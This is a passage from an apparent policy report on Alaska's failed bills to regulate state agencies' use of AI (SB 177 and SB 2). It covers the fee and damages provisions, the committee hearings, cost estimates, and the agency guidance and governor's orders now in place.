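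To win punitive damages, Ruth would have needed clear and convincing evidence that the board acted outrageously or with reckless indifference. The award would usually have been limited to $500,000 or three times her compensatory damages, whichever was greater. Half of any punitive award in Alaska goes to the state's general fund, so the state would have recovered half of the punitive damages it paid.

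#### Attorney fees

SB 177 would have given a successful plaintiff "full reasonable attorney fees and costs". Alaska's Civil Rule 82 makes the loser pay only part of the winner's fees. A plaintiff who wins money at trial receives 20% of the first $25,000 of the judgment and 10% of the rest toward fees, according to the schedule in WomensLaw's *Rule 82. Attorney's Fees*. In most American courts, each side pays its own lawyer, and *The Plaintiff's Plight* (Naiman, 2022) reports that Alaska is the only state with a general rule that the loser contributes.

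The difference could decide whether a case like Ruth's was worth bringing. The figures below are for her $40,000 claim, assuming it goes to trial, her lawyer reasonably charges $60,000, and she wins no punitive damages. They leave out interest and other costs.

| | Rule 82 | SB 177 |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Agency's payment toward her fees | $6,500 | $60,000 |
| Her lawyer's bill | $60,000 | $60,000 |
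| What Ruth has left | −$13,500 | $40,000 |

Losing would still have been expensive for Ruth. The bill's fee clause helped only people who had suffered harm, so if the board had won, Rule 82 would probably have determined how much of the state's fees she owed. As Naiman explains, a defendant who wins at trial generally recovers 30% of its reasonable fees. If the state had spent $50,000 in reasonable fees, Ruth would have owed it $15,000.

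On 4 April, Hughes said that the issues around litigation needed further work, work suited to the Judiciary Committee, according to the Alaska State Legislature's minutes. State Affairs removed employees as defendants less than three weeks later, but its minutes record no discussion of punitive damages or attorney fees in suits against agencies.

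## Hearings, cost and the bill's fate

### Three hearings

The Senate State Affairs Committee heard SB 177 on 1 February, 4 April and 23 April 2024, for less than two hours in all. Six people from outside the Legislature testified. None opposed the bill, and three spoke only about its election rules. The minutes paraphrase the speakers, so the wording is mostly the clerk's.

| Hearing | Witness | Affiliation | Subject |
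|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Spence Purnell | Reason Foundation | Agency rules, lawsuits, definitions |
| 1 February | Daniel Castro | ITIF | Deepfakes |
| 1 February | Nate Persily | Stanford Law School | Deepfakes |
| 1 February | Robert Weissman | Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group | Deepfakes |
| 4 April | No outside witness on SB 177 | | |
| 23 April | Helena Wisniewski | University of Alaska Anchorage, speaking for herself | Agency rules, and briefly deepfakes |
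| 23 April | Jeremy Creech | Technology worker from Wasilla, speaking for himself | Agency rules |

The election rules changed in ways that witnesses had suggested. In February, Weissman asked for a right to seek court orders against undisclosed deepfakes and an exemption for satire. By April, version S included both.

The agency rules got much less attention. Purnell thought the state might benefit from an inventory of its AI, and he liked that the bill was less invasive than some alternatives. His main criticism was that it defined AI too broadly, and Hughes already wanted to narrow the definition. When the bill left the committee, it still did not specify when an agency would have to notify people, who would decide an appeal, or what would happen to someone who refused consent. The minutes of the three hearings record no questions about any of these points.

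On 4 April senators asked Hughes one question about agencies, which concerned rules-based systems. Their other questions were about satire, invented personas and broadcasters' liability. On 23 April the committee took public testimony for five and a half minutes. Wisniewski, a professor, said it was the right time for a basic framework for agencies and praised the bill for covering "the four pillars" of responsible AI, according to the Alaska State Legislature's minutes. The minutes don't list the pillars.

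Creech said he had shared the draft with others in the technology industry, who generally thought the changes were necessary. That doesn't necessarily contradict Hughes's account of industry pushback, since local technologists and large vendors have different interests. Whoever objected did so outside the hearings and got the committee to drop web publication of assessments, a larger concession than any witness on the agency rules obtained.

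No one testified for the Department of Administration, which would have run the inventory and written the regulations. The department's main contribution to the record was its cost estimate. No licensing board or benefits office described its software to the committee.

The House State Affairs Committee introduced a companion bill, HB 306, on 2 February. BillTrack50's *AK HB306* lists a committee hearing on 19 March as the last action.

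### What the bill would have cost

Bill Smith, the state's chief information officer, prepared the fiscal note. He estimated that the bill would cost $5.375 million in its first year and $2.829 million in each of the next five, or $19.52 million over six years. The department would have hired 16 full-time programmers.

| Item | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| One programmer in the Office of Information Technology | $188,500 | $188,500 |
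| Fifteen programmers for the departments | $2,497,500 | $2,497,500 |
| Contractors to design and install a tracking system | $2,525,000 | – |
| Software | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Equipment and supplies | $64,000 | $8,000 |
| Training | – | $20,000 |
| Legal fees | – | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$5,375,000** | **$2,829,000** |

Salaries and benefits make up $16.1 million of the six-year total. The money was to come from interagency receipts, which are payments other agencies make to the department for its services, so those agencies would have paid the cost from their own budgets.

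The estimate looks too high in one respect. SB 177 required an inventory every two years, but Smith priced a permanent program for "tracking and monitoring" AI. He didn't estimate how many systems the programmers would track or explain why a department with two or three systems would need a full-time programmer. Most of the eight subjects in an impact assessment, such as human oversight and the appeals process, don't involve programming.

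In other respects the estimate looks too low. It has no line for the staff who would review appeals by hand, and all 15 positions are for departments, none for the University. It budgets $5,000 a year for legal fees, which is very little for a bill that let people sue agencies and recover their lawyers' full fees. If Ruth, the hypothetical nurse, had won her $40,000 and her $60,000 in fees, the state would have paid $100,000, equal to twenty years of that budget, though the money might have come from another account.

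The minutes paraphrase Hughes as predicting in February that limiting the bill to generative AI would "greatly reduce" the estimate. Version S made that change, but the department never published a new estimate. The note attached to the committee substitute on 24 April is the one Smith prepared on 25 January for the original bill, and it is still labeled the "initial version". Its analysis opens with two paragraphs about a different bill, which would raise the tobacco age to 21, and its effect on the Public Defender Agency.

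The 2024 record does not show whether Hughes's prediction was right. A narrower bill would surely have meant fewer systems to catalog. But the number 15 suggests that Smith simply assigned one programmer to each department. If he did, a narrower bill would have cost less only if he had decided that some departments could share a programmer.

### Three weeks too late

The committee sent the bill on without objection on 23 April. In its report the next day, Senators Bill Wielechowski and Jesse Bjorkman recommended passing the bill, Kelly Merrick made no recommendation, and the chair, Scott Kawasaki, recommended amending it, according to Open States' *SB 177*. The fifth member, Matt Claman, isn't listed. Merrick's position is a little odd, because she had stressed the bill's importance on 4 April and had made the motion to send it on.

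SB 177 still had to go through the Judiciary Committee, and on 24 April, with about three weeks left in the session, the Senate added a referral to the Finance Committee after Judiciary. The State Affairs Committee had let nine weeks pass between its first two hearings on the bill. Open States records no hearing or other action in Judiciary. The bill died when the Legislature adjourned in mid-May. BillTrack50 gives 16 May as the date the House companion died.

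State Affairs had also sponsored a milder proposal, SB 262, which would have created a task force to report to the Legislature every year on AI's risks, benefits and possible regulation. Its model was a Texas council that studied state agencies' systems. At the 4 April hearing, David Edmonson of TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, supported the idea and said ten members was about the right size, according to the Alaska State Legislature's minutes. The committee then added four legislators to the task force and moved SB 262 out on the same afternoon as SB 177.

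Hughes told the committee that a working group would be valuable for identifying changes to the framework over time, so the two bills could have worked together. House members proposed a new task force less than a year later, which suggests that SB 262 did not become law.

### The second attempt

Hughes introduced SB 2 on 22 January 2025, and the Senate again referred it to State Affairs and Judiciary. Its agency rules closely followed the committee substitute, apart from one corrected cross-reference. The bill still set no deadline for the department's regulations or time limit for an appeal. It also kept the clauses on punitive damages and attorney fees, although Hughes had said in 2024 that the litigation issues needed more work.

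State Affairs heard the bill once, on 29 April 2025, with three of its five members present. Hughes suggested that the committee might remove the deepfake section because other bills now covered the subject, which would have left a bill only about state agencies. The same invited witnesses, Purnell, Castro and Persily, again spent most of their time on deepfakes, according to the Alaska State Legislature's minutes. Mike Coons, a Wasilla resident testifying for himself, supported the bill as a first protection for responsible government use of AI and wanted final decisions left to human judgment.

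Some of the information the committee received about the agency rules was out of date. The slides from Hughes's office still listed consent for sharing data between agencies and multi-factor authentication for vendors, both of which version S had replaced a year earlier. Castro (2025) made a similar mistake in *Testimony of Daniel Castro*, warning that personal liability would drive technologists out of government. That was a fair objection to the original SB 177, but SB 2 allowed suits only against agencies.

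Castro's point about data sharing did apply. He wanted lawmakers to make it easier for agencies to share data in the public interest, with safeguards such as removing names, but SB 2 would have required a notice to each person before almost any transfer.

The senators were more concerned about money. Hughes argued that the estimated cost was unnecessary because responsible use of AI should streamline work, not require more staff. A tool may well save a caseworker time, but someone still has to assess it, and the department's 2024 estimate was for that work. Her doubts about the number of new staff were more persuasive.

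Kawasaki gave the cost as $5.6 million for operations and $2.5 million for contractual services. The second amount is probably part of the first, as in the 2024 note, where the $5.375 million total included $2.525 million for contractors. The Alaska State Legislature's *SB 2* page shows no published fiscal note, though FastDemocracy's *An Act relating to disclosure of election-related deepfakes* includes one among the hearing documents.

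If $5.6 million was the first-year total, the estimate had risen by about 4% since 2024, even though SB 2 had limited the inventory and assessments to generative AI from the start. That is evidence against Hughes's prediction, but it isn't conclusive, because the department may have updated its old figures for higher salaries without reassessing how much work the narrower bill required.

Senator Elvi Gray-Jackson thought AI was moving too quickly for a task force and offered to help lower the bill's cost so that it could advance. Kawasaki said he would work with Hughes to speed the bill up and that Finance would need to review it. He then held the bill and kept public testimony open. Two letters of support arrived for the committee's meeting on 13 May, but the Legislature's page lists no second hearing.

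Hughes resigned from the Senate on 14 November 2025 to run for governor (KTOO, *Alaska Republican Senator Shelley Hughes resigns to pursue gubernatorial campaign*, 2025). She had belonged to the minority caucus, so the bill may have had limited prospects even while she was in the Senate. Republicans in her district proposed three successors, including Representative Cathy Tilton (Alaska Public Media, *Even with no election the Alaska Legislature is in flux*, 2025). Governor Mike Dunleavy chose Tilton on 26 November.

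At the end of May 2026, the Legislature's page still showed SB 2 in State Affairs, and in August FastDemocracy still listed the April 2025 hearing as its last action. The 2026 regular session was that Legislature's last. SB 2 therefore did not get as far as SB 177, which had cleared its first committee.

### The task force that never met

Representative George Rauscher introduced the House's new proposal, House Concurrent Resolution 3 (HCR 3), in February 2025. The original version would have created a task force of three senators and four representatives to examine how Alaska develops, uses and regulates AI. The group was to report by 31 January 2026 and disband two days later, according to the Alaska Legislative Affairs Agency's *Fiscal Note Analysis* (2025).

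A House committee approved a rewritten version of HCR 3 in April 2025, and all five members who signed the committee's report recommended passing it. The Alaska State Legislature's *HCR 3* page shows that the House sent it to Finance on 11 April and lists no hearing there. Rauscher also left his seat to fill another vacancy in the Senate, according to the Office of the Governor of Alaska's *Governor Dunleavy Appoints George Rauscher and Cathy Tilton to Alaska State Senate* (2025). LegiList's *HCR 3* still listed the resolution as in committee in July 2026, almost six months after the original deadline for the task force's report.

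Gray-Jackson's objection assumed that a task force would delay legislation. In the event, Alaska got neither a task force nor SB 2.

### What governs agencies now

As of mid-2026, Alaska had enacted no law specifically about the behavior of AI systems, according to ungovr's legislative tracker *Alaska* (2026). General laws on privacy, discrimination and hearings still apply when an agency uses AI. Agencies otherwise work under internal guidance and the governor's orders.

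The department has an AI Guidance Memo and an AI addendum to the security plans that agencies write for their systems. Smith (2025), in *Presentation to Senate State Affairs Committee*, described the memo as guidance on existing security policies for data and AI. He also listed employee awareness campaigns and updates to the acceptable use policy. His February 2025 slides contain no mention of a public inventory, notice to residents or a right to human review. They show that the state was already offering employees an AI assistant for office software, along with tools for building custom applications.

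On 4 August 2025, Governor Dunleavy issued *Administrative Order No. 359*, which requires every executive branch agency to use AI in an annual review of state spending and to recommend where else AI could make government more efficient. The order sets no safeguards for people affected by AI-assisted decisions. It stays in effect until a governor revokes it.

*Administrative Order No. 360*, from the Office of the Governor of Alaska, directs agencies to use technology such as AI to digitize and automate permitting information and, as far as the law allows, to make the reasons for permit decisions available to applicants. SB 177 would have covered many more kinds of decisions, but it never required agencies to give reasons for them.

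The University of Alaska, which SB 177 would have treated as a state agency, has written its own rules. Its *Generative AI Security Standard* tells users not to put internal or restricted data into a generative AI tool unless the university has approved the tool for that kind of data. Its *New University GenAI policies and guidelines now available* (2025) announced a list of products that the university's technology office had evaluated, including those approved for broad use. The list is the nearest thing in Alaska to Hughes's inventory, but it covers products employees may use rather than systems that help make decisions about people.

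Meanwhile, the state is looking at the kind of systems Hughes wanted to regulate. In a notice of 25 November 2025, the Alaska Department of Administration (2025) described AI features for a state mobile app that would fill in forms, retrieve documents and check eligibility for services. It also wanted AI agents that could exchange data with older state systems on their own. SB 2 would have required notice, an impact assessment and a way to appeal to a human for eligibility checks that could affect someone's finances or health.
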